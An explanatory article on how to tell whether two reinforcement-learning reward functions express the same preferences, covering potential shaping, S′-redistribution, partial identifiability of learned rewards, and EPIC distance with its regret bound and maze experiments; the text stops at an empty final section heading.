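# Measuring how far two agents' preferences agree in reinforcement learning

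## When two reward functions express the same preferences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it a large total of numerical rewards. The reward function is the rule that assigns these rewards. In this framework, it fully specifies the agent's preferences, so finding out whether two agents, or an agent and its user, want the same thing means comparing their reward functions.

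The question matters in practice because people can seldom write down the right reward function by hand. They can for a board game, but for most other tasks, especially those that involve dealing with people, developers fit a reward function to data about human behaviour or judgement. They then need to know how far the result departs from what those people had in mind. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several measures of that gap, including EPIC distance, which needs no trained policy, and STARC metrics, which give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Anyone designing such a measure must first decide which differences between reward functions count, because two functions can have very different numbers and favour exactly the same behaviour, or have nearly identical numbers and favour opposite behaviour.

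### Terms and a small example

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states and a set of actions; transition dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next; a distribution over starting states; a discount factor γ between 0 and 1; and a reward function R, which gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′. A policy is a rule that fixes with what probability the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

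G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of G over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the dynamics. An optimal policy maximises J. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy ordering of R in a given environment. Regret is the expected return, under the reward one cares about, that an agent loses by not following a better policy.

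A simple example is an environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "go to 1" and "go to 2", which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward R_A is 1 whenever the agent arrives in state 2, even if it was there already, and 0 otherwise. Starting in state 1, an agent that always chooses "go to 2" has a discounted return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An agent that alternates between the states has a return of 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and an agent that never leaves state 1 has a return of 0. Always going to 2 is optimal, so the regret of alternating is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

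### How rewards come from data

Demonstrations are one source of data. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes how someone acts and infers the reward they were pursuing. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions depend on rewards. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β·Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally from then on, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists these as two of the three standard models. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the demonstrator gives up some return to keep their choice of actions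 as random as possible.

The other common source is comparisons. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and says which is better. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model of such choices:

P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))]

Under this assumption, people choose at random between stretches of equal return and make fewer mistakes as the gap in return grows. An algorithm then adjusts a candidate reward to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all influential research on reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way, but they think the assumption is mistaken and propose another.

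### Comparisons that fail

The L2 distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entry-by-entry differences, is a poor measure of how far their preferences agree. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, it can be large when the preferences are identical and small when they are opposite. Multiplying a reward R by 100 multiplies the expected return of every policy by 100, so R and 100R rank policies alike however far apart they are. For a tiny positive ε, the rewards εR and −εR are close together but rank policies in opposite order. In the two-state example, with the moves listed in the order 1→1, 1→2, 2→1, 2→2, the reward R_A is 0, 1, 0, 1. Its L2 distance from 100R_A is about 140. The distance between 0.01R_A and −0.01R_A is less than 0.03, although the first sends the agent to state 2 and the second keeps it away.

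Testing a learned reward on held-out data, as is usual in supervised learning, shows only whether it is accurate for steps like those in the test set. Training an agent on the reward shifts its behaviour towards steps that the reward overvalues. Suppose that all the test data come from agents that left state 1 at once, and that the learned reward equals R_A except that it gives 5 for staying in state 1. The error on the test set is zero, but an agent that optimises this reward settles in state 1, a move that never appears in the test set, and receives zero reward under R_A from then on.

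Researchers have most commonly evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation because each reward requires a full run of reinforcement learning. If the resulting agent behaves badly, the cause may be failed training rather than a bad reward. The more dangerous error is to mistake a bad reward for a good one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and an observer would notice nothing wrong. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least. Skalse and colleagues add that a purely empirical method cannot be used to prove anything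 about a learning algorithm in advance.

None of the three methods compares the preferences themselves, which is what these failures have in common. A better comparison must start by defining exactly when two reward functions express the same preferences.

### Affine changes of utility

For single choices without a time dimension, the answer goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two utility functions U₁ and U₂ on a finite set of outcomes give the same ranking of all lotteries over those outcomes by expected utility exactly when U₂ = aU₁ + b for some constants a > 0 and b. This change, called a positive affine transformation, preserves the ranking because it multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant.

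Conversely, if U₁ and U₂ rank all lotteries the same way, then U₂ = aU₁ + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Under U₁, any outcome x has the same expected utility as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Because U₂ ranks lotteries as U₁ does, x and that lottery also have equal expected utility under U₂. The utility of x is therefore the same fraction p of the way from worst to best under both functions, which makes the relation between them linear.

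In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are trajectories and the utility of a trajectory is its return. Skalse and Abate extend the same argument to lotteries over infinite trajectories. But a reward function assigns numbers to single steps, and the return sums them, so many different changes to the rewards have the same effect on the return.

### Potential shaping

Adding a constant c to every reward is a simple case. It adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and therefore changes no preference. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Their question arose from a practical habit: designers add extra rewards to guide an agent that learns too slowly, and the additions sometimes change what the agent ends up doing. The safe additions take the form

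γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The proof is a telescoping sum. Over the first n steps of a trajectory the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, the average of −Φ over the starting states, and the ordering of policies stays the same under any dynamics. Adding a constant c to the reward is the special case in which Φ equals c/(γ − 1) everywhere.

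In the two-state example, let Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4. Shaping then adds 0 on the move 1→1, 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 on 1→2, 0 − 4 = −4 on 2→1 and 2 − 4 = −2 on 2→2. The shaped reward on these moves is therefore 0, 3, −4, −1, where R_A was 0, 1, 0, 1. Although the shaped reward penalizes the agent for staying in state 2 and R_A rewards it, the returns of the four deterministic policies show that the two reward functions express the same preferences.

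| Policy | From state 1, R_A | From state 1, shaped | From state 2, R_A | From state 2, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Shuttle | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −10/3 |
| Stay in the starting state | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Shaping leaves every policy's return from state 1 unchanged and lowers its return from state 2 by 4. The L2 distance between R_A and its shaped version is about 4.9, while the distance between R_A and its opposite, −R_A, is only about 2.8.

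Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added term is not a potential shaping term, then adding it changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition dynamics. In Gleave and colleagues' restatement, the old and new sets of optimal policies then have no member in common. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of addition that is sure to preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics are unknown, although other additions may be harmless in some environments.

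Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping of a reward is equivalent to adding a constant to the returns from each starting state. Suppose that two rewards give returns that differ by a fixed amount on all trajectories from some state. Any trajectory from another state can be the tail of a trajectory from the first, so the returns from each other state also differ by a fixed amount, though this amount may vary between states. Let Φ(s) be G₁ − G₂ on trajectories that start in s. A return is the first reward plus γ times the return of the rest, so Φ(s) = R₁(s, a, s′) − R₂(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Combining shaping with positive scaling of the reward therefore corresponds to a positive affine change of the return.

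### S′-redistribution

Potential shaping is harmless whatever the dynamics. Once the dynamics are known, there is more freedom. When an action leads by chance to one of several next states, only its average reward enters the expected return of a policy. One can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, and if the average stays the same, so does the expected return of every policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced this change under the name S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the random next state. Two rewards differ by it when, for every state s and action a,

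E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

with the average taken over the transition probabilities. The definition also permits any change at all to the reward for a step that never happens.

The actions in the two-state example always succeed, so S′-redistribution can change the reward only for impossible steps, such as choosing "go to 2" and landing in 1. Suppose instead that each action fails a quarter of the time and puts the agent in the other state. Under R_A, the average reward is now ¾ for "go to 2" and ¼ for "go to 1". An altered reward could agree with R_A about "go to 1" but give −1 when "go to 2" succeeds and 6 when it fails. Its average for "go to 2" is ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 6 = ¾, the same as under R_A, so the two rewards give every policy the same expected return. If the actions always succeed, however, the altered reward gives −1 for arriving in state 2 and 0 for arriving in state 1, which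 is R_A with its sign reversed.

Skalse and Abate give a similar example with two reward functions on a grid. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Both functions then give an expected reward of 1 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down. When movement is reliable, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

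### The policy-ordering theorem

Two reward functions have the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and S′-redistribution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this, and the later distances between reward functions rely heavily on this result.

One direction is easy to prove. Scaling multiplies every J by the same positive number, shaping shifts every J by the same amount, and S′-redistribution does not change J, so none of them changes the ordering of policies.

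The other half begins with the fact that J is linear. It is the sum, over all steps, of the reward for a step times the expected discounted number of times the policy takes it. The lottery argument therefore applies to policies as well as outcomes, and two rewards that order policies alike must satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a positive. Multiplying R₁ by a and shaping it with a potential that equals −b in the starting states makes the two expected returns equal for every policy. The remaining question is which rewards have the same expected return for every policy. After averaging over next states, which S′-redistribution allows, a reward for n states and m actions is a list of nm numbers. The changes to this list that leave every J unchanged form a space of n − 1 dimensions. Shaping with potentials that average to zero over the starting states already produces an (n − 1)-dimensional space of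 such changes, so it produces all of them.

In the two-state example, the theorem reduces to comparing a pair of numbers for each reward. The first is how much higher the return from state 1 is if the agent moves to 2 and stays there than if it stays in 1. The second is how much higher the return from state 2 is if the agent stays there than if it moves to 1 and stays there. Two rewards order all policies in this environment the same way exactly when one pair is a positive multiple of the other. The pair is (2, 2) for R_A and also for the shaped reward, since −2 − (−4) = 2. It is (200, 200) for 100R_A and (−2, −2) for −R_A.

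### Agreement on the best policy only

Sharing an ordering is a stronger condition than sharing the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues also characterise the weaker condition. Every reward with the same optimal policies as a given one can be constructed by choosing any function ψ of the state as the new value of each state, then setting the rewards so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) for each action that was optimal in s and is less than ψ(s) for every other action. The shortfall for those other actions can be any size, so two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the suboptimal policies differently.

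A variant of R_A gives a numerical example of the effect seen with A, B and C. The variant gives a reward of −10 for the move 2→1, so the four rewards are 0, 1, −10, 1. Going to state 2 and remaining there is still optimal from either state, so two fully trained agents would behave identically. But from state 1, shuttling earns (1 − 5)/(1 − ¼) = −16/3 under the variant, less than the 0 for never leaving, whereas under R_A shuttling is better than never leaving. If the environment changes so that nothing can remain in state 2, an agent with R_A shuttles, while an agent with the variant stays in state 1, at a regret of 4/3 under R_A.

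Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. The whole ordering of policies also matters in practice, even when the environment never changes. As Skalse and colleagues mention, reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to reach the best policy, and the policy they return then depends on how the reward ranks the ones they did find.

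### Agreement in one environment or in all

The policy-ordering theorem concerns one environment. Shaping depends on that environment's γ, and S′-redistribution depends on its transition probabilities. Agreement that survives a change of dynamics requires a stronger condition. One such condition is that two rewards agree on every lottery over trajectories from a given state, including lotteries that no policy could produce. By a result of Skalse and Abate, rewards that meet this condition can differ only by shaping and positive scaling, not by S′-redistribution.

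This condition is slightly stronger than equal policy orderings under all possible dynamics, as a counterexample from Skalse and Abate shows. Let two rewards be zero on all steps except those that take action a₁ in state s₁. The first gives 1 if that action leads back to s₁ and 0.5 if it leads to s₂, while the second gives 0.5 and 1. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Yet under any given dynamics, each has a single positive average for taking a₁ in s₁ and zero for everything else, so one is a positive multiple of the other. The multiplier depends on the dynamics, but the two rewards always order policies the same way. Nobody seems to have fully described the pairs for which this holds, and Skalse and Abate leave the question for more careful analysis.

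"The same preferences" has several meanings, some stronger than others, and the appropriate one depends on the use. Agreement on the best policy is enough for deploying an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but not for claiming that an agent shares someone's goals in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

Human data limit how precisely a reward can be learned, and Skalse and colleagues worked out this limit for each of the usual data sources. They assume unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, so more data from the same source can't resolve the ambiguity that remains. Economists and statisticians call a quantity with this kind of ambiguity partially identifiable. The table gives the main cases for a fixed environment and a known β.

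| What the algorithm observes | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, long or short | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories from the starting states | Shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states; rewards for steps out of reach |
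| Choices between lotteries over such trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |

Demonstrations by an optimal agent reveal the least about the reward function. They are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment but, except in trivial cases, not enough to recover the ordering of policies. Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent reveal more because the agent makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequencies of its mistakes show how much each action is worth. Its policy determines the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which never affect the ordering, so the learned reward orders policies correctly in that environment.

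Mistakes also make comparisons more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of the odds of a choice equals β times the difference in return, so a person who prefers one stretch of behaviour to another about 73 per cent of the time reveals a gap in return of 1/β. Enough repeated comparisons, including comparisons of single steps with no steps at all, determine the reward of every step that can occur. A person who never errs would always choose the better stretch, whatever the margin, and would reveal only the order. For such error-free comparisons, Skalse and colleagues can only bound the remaining ambiguity. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant always leaves the comparisons unchanged, and in some environments so does any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero. The order alone is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes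 are uncertain, because an agent must then weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

This precision depends on the exact shape of the noise, and nobody has reason to think human error has that shape. Knox and colleagues dispute a more basic assumption, that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. They describe two clips of a car. In one it speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash; in the other it escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip therefore has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to the regret of the stretch, meaning how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so when people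 make no errors, when episodes can vary in length, or when each clip is a single step.

This is compatible with the finding that noisy comparisons determine nearly everything, because the two results assume different kinds of comparison. Knox and colleagues consider pairs of clips of equal length, where a constant added to every reward cancels out, even though it affects whether finishing is worthwhile in a task that can end early. Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, so the constant does not cancel out. Knox and colleagues also concluded from experiments with human volunteers in a grid world that the regret model predicts real preferences better, which counts against treating the Bradley–Terry results as a description of what human data contain.

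A wrong behavioural model can harm reward learning more than missing data does. Skalse and Abate studied which errors in the model still let an algorithm learn a reward that orders policies correctly. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong value of the parameter β, and one that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any error.

An ambiguity that is harmless in the original environment can become serious in a new one. Suppose an algorithm learns a reward from behaviour under one set of transition probabilities and someone uses that reward under another. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, S′-redistribution under the old dynamics can give the average reward under the new dynamics any value, so the data do not constrain it. In the slippery version of the two-state example, R_A and the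 altered reward explain the same behaviour equally well, but they become opposites when the actions become reliable.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect through shaping. At γ = 0.5, no demonstration can distinguish R_A from the shaped reward 0, 3, −4, −1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 and always goes to 2 earns 3 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −6 under the shaped reward, while an agent that stays in 1 earns 0. The potentials no longer cancel, and the shaped reward now ranks all policies in the reverse of R_A's order. With a larger potential, a smaller change in γ is enough. If γ rises only to 0.51, any Φ(2) above 100 reverses the order. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reversal is possible for any difference in γ, however small, provided that the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes.

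Considering only rewards that depend on the state and the action, but not on the next state, removes part of the problem because no two such rewards differ by S′-redistribution alone. This restriction helps only if the person's true reward also has that form, and Skalse and Abate judge that it changes little overall.

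## EPIC distance, which needs no trained policy

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues proposed it so that developers could check a learned reward without training a policy on it, and they believe it was the first quantitative method to allow this. EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. This step is called canonicalisation. The distance then depends on how closely the two standard versions correlate over a chosen distribution of transitions, where a transition is one step from a state through an action to a next state.

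Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, which preserve the optimal policies under any dynamics, therefore have a distance of 0. EPIC does not cancel S′-redistribution, because that change is harmless only for particular transition probabilities, which canonicalisation does not use.

### How canonicalisation cancels shaping

To canonicalise a reward R, one first chooses a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let S and S′ be independent random states and A a random action with these distributions. The canonical reward is

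C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s when the action is random and the destination is drawn from the chosen distribution of states. Shaping R by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes every term of the formula, but the changes add up to zero.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
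| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m |

A high potential in s′ raises the reward for arriving there and lowers the average reward for leaving, so adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the increase. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s removes the −Φ(s) in the original step, because both contain that term. Only constants remain, and the overall average term cancels them because S and S′ have the same distribution, so Φ has the same average in both places.

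Canonicalisation does not change the preferences that R expresses, because the terms it adds are a potential shaping. The potential of each state is, up to a constant, the average reward for leaving that state.

In the two-state example, with uniform distributions over states and actions, the reward R_A is 0, 1, 0, 1 on the moves 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2, so it averages 0.5 for leaving either state. Its canonical value on the move 1→2 is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The shaped version, 0, 3, −4, −1, averages 1.5 for leaving state 1, −2.5 for leaving state 2 and −0.5 overall. Its canonical value on the same move is 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. On all four moves, both rewards canonicalise to −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5.

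Because S′ is independent of the state and action before it, the averages include steps that the environment may not allow. Gleave and colleagues accept this deliberately because a step that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. The drawback, raised in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that a learned reward can be inaccurate on steps unlike any in its training data.

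An error on one transition also spreads to others through the averages. If a learned reward is wrong by λ on the transition from x through action u to x′, the terms added by canonicalisation change by up to λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is probability under the chosen distributions. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend distributions that cover many states and actions, so that no single transition has much influence.

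### Correlation over a coverage distribution

The Pearson distance between two random quantities is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. The EPIC distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical versions, computed over a coverage distribution that determines how much each transition counts. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so the EPIC distance between R and 100R is 0.

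The distance is 0 when the two canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. Above 0.71, the rewards therefore tend to move in opposite directions. Because of the square root, a distance as small as 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

The table gives the EPIC distance from R_A to several other rewards in the two-state example, with all transitions weighted equally.

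| Reward | On 1→1, 1→2, 2→1, 2→2 | Canonical version | Distance from R_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_A, shaped | 0, 3, −4, −1 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| R_A with a penalty for leaving state 2 | 0, 1, −10, 1 | 0.75, −0.75, −4.25, 4.25 | 0.46 |
| Reward for switching state | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 |
| R_A with a bonus for staying in state 1 | 5, 1, 0, 1 | 2.625, −2.625, 0.125, −0.125 | 0.93 |
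| −R_A | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |

Without canonicalisation, the correlation between R_A and its shaped version would be 0.6 and the distance 0.45, although the two express the same preferences. The reward with the penalty has the same optimal policies as R_A but ranks the other policies differently, and its distance of 0.46 reflects this. The reward with the bonus had no error on the held-out test data, but its distance from R_A under uniform coverage is close to the maximum.

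EPIC distance is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and can be zero between two different functions. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate, for example because each value requires a human judgement. A benchmark's creators can collect enough data once to build a stand-in within a distance ε of the true reward. Any learned reward is then at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in.

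Outside benchmarks, there is seldom a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters, because a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a mistaken assumption about human behaviour, since they may then all learn the same wrong reward.

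In large environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from samples. They take one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and another of random states and actions, and use the second batch to approximate the averages for each transition in the first. With 32,768 samples in each batch, this requires about a billion evaluations of the reward function but relatively few steps in the environment.

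### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for rewards R₁ and R₂, and let D be the EPIC distance between the rewards. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂D/(1 − γ).

The left side is the regret under R₁ of following π₂. On the right, ‖R₁‖₂ is the root mean square of R₁ over the coverage distribution, and K is a number such that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy often makes a transition that is rare in the coverage distribution, K is large and the bound is weak. If the coverage distribution gives that transition zero probability, no finite K exists.

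The proof first rescales both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1. Their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is then at most 2D. Under either optimal policy, the expected absolute difference at each time step is at most K times that average, so the policy's expected returns under the two rescaled rewards differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Since π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the second reward, it falls short of π₁ under the first by at most twice this bound. Returning to the original scale multiplies the shortfall by the root mean square of the first canonical reward, which is at most four times that of the reward before canonicalisation.

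The rescaling step relies on the canonical rewards averaging zero. They do when the coverage distribution samples the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions used for canonicalisation. EPIC's definition allows other coverage distributions, but Skalse and colleagues point out that these break some of the theoretical results. Most of the experiments use transitions from an agent's rollouts, which do not meet the condition because the next state depends on the current one.

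Uniform coverage satisfies this condition. K is then at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, regardless of the dynamics. The bound therefore applies even to untested environments, whereas training a policy and observing it reveals the regret in only one environment.

However, the guarantee can be very loose. In the two-state example with uniform coverage, K is 8, the root mean square of R_A is about 0.71 and 1/(1 − γ) is 2, so the bound is about 181 times the distance. Regret in this environment cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.011, or correlations above 0.9997. For the switching reward, the bound is 128, but an agent that starts in state 1 and optimises that reward has a regret of 2/3.

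The bound also depends on the size of R₁ rather than on the range of returns that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC distance does not bound regret as a share of that range.

With continuous states, an optimal policy may keep to a thin path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution. Arbitrary changes to the reward along that path could then change the regret without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward cannot change faster than a fixed rate between neighbouring transitions. Their continuous version of the bound replaces K with a form of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

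A large distance does not imply a large regret. The reward with the penalty for leaving state 2 is 0.46 away from R_A, but its optimal policy has no regret as long as the actions work reliably. No other distance between rewards could bound regret from below in every environment either. If the next state is random and independent of the agent's action, all policies visit the same states with the same probabilities. For rewards that depend only on the state, every policy then earns the same return, so no choice of reward leads to regret.

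### Comparison with two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own. One, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. ERC is easy to compute, and shaping does not affect it in long discounted episodes that all start in the same state. If the starting states differ, shaping adds a different amount to the returns from each, which can raise or lower the correlation.

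In the two-state example, running each of the four deterministic policies once from each state gives eight episodes. Shaping lowers only the returns from state 2, so the correlation between the original and shaped returns is about 0.25 and the ERC distance is about 0.61, even though the preferences are the same.

Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version closest to the other, comparing them entry by entry. It then divides the remaining gap by the gap that would remain if the first reward were zero everywhere. The division is necessary because rescaling can shrink any reward towards zero, which would make every pair look close if both rewards were free to vary. Like EPIC, NPEC ignores shaping and scaling, but it isn't always symmetric, and outside small environments it requires an optimisation that may not reach the minimum.

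In the PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 for being within 0.05 of the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. The estimated EPIC distance between them was below 0.001. For an equivalent pair, NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. In a more complex simulation of a hopping robot, NPEC estimates often exceeded 1, the maximum possible true value.

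ERC did better than EPIC in one respect in the hopping task. The EPIC distance between rewards for running and for backflips was about 0.71 regardless of direction, while the ERC distance was smaller when both rewarded movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues therefore see some use for ERC but advise against relying on it alone.

EPIC was also much faster than NPEC. For 25 comparisons in PointMass, a version of EPIC that used fewer samples took 17 seconds and gave 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours and gave intervals as wide as 0.32. Comparing the rewards by training policies would have taken about four hours with only three runs per reward.

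Two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy on a three-by-three grid when movement is reliable, which is to take the middle row to the goal. Under Cliff, though, the squares below that row carry a penalty of 4. If the agent may slip, its best route under Cliff is along the top row, where it incurs a penalty of 1 but stays away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, whereas an observer using the rollout method on the reliable grid could wrongly treat them as equivalent.

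### Learned rewards in a changing maze

The main experiment tested whether EPIC distance predicts what happens when an agent optimises a learned reward. In PointMaze, a simulated point mass has to move around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for this task by four methods, trained new policies on each and measured their returns under the true reward. They repeated the policy training in a second maze, where the wall was moved to block the old route.

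Regression fitted a neural network directly to values of the true reward. The preference method used comparisons between short clips. The other two rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations by training a reward together with a policy called the generator. One AIRL reward depended on the state alone and the other on the state and action. All the data were synthetic. The values and comparisons came from the true reward, and the demonstrations came from an agent trained on it.

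The coverage distributions came from three policies in the training maze. One acted at random, one was an expert, and the third switched between the two at random moments. The table also includes Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand to defeat their own measures. Returns are negative in this task, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
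|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the learned rewards with a low EPIC distance from the true reward led to good policies. The rewards learned by regression and from preferences were within 0.1 of the true reward, and policies trained on them earned returns close to those from training on the true reward itself. Both AIRL rewards were far from the true reward, and policies trained on them failed. The AIRL reward based on state and action was negatively correlated with the true reward after canonicalisation. Distance and regret also moved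 together while the rewards were still being learned, not only across the four finished functions.

The final results still separate only into one good pair and one bad pair, and give little information about finer differences. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward even did better than policies trained on the true reward. A return depends on how well policy training succeeds as well as on the reward.

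The AIRL generators earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward, so anyone who judged the AIRL rewards by their generators' behaviour would have wrongly approved them. The rewards seem reasonable on the transitions the generators made, but a new policy, which starts by exploring other transitions, learned the wrong behaviour from them.

EPIC distances depended less on the choice of coverage distribution than the baselines, NPEC and ERC, did. With EPIC, the state-only AIRL reward was five to eight times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was, under all three coverage distributions. With NPEC, that ratio was 96 under random rollouts and 2 under expert rollouts. With ERC, it was 22 under random rollouts and about 1.5 under expert rollouts.

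### Mirage and the choice of coverage

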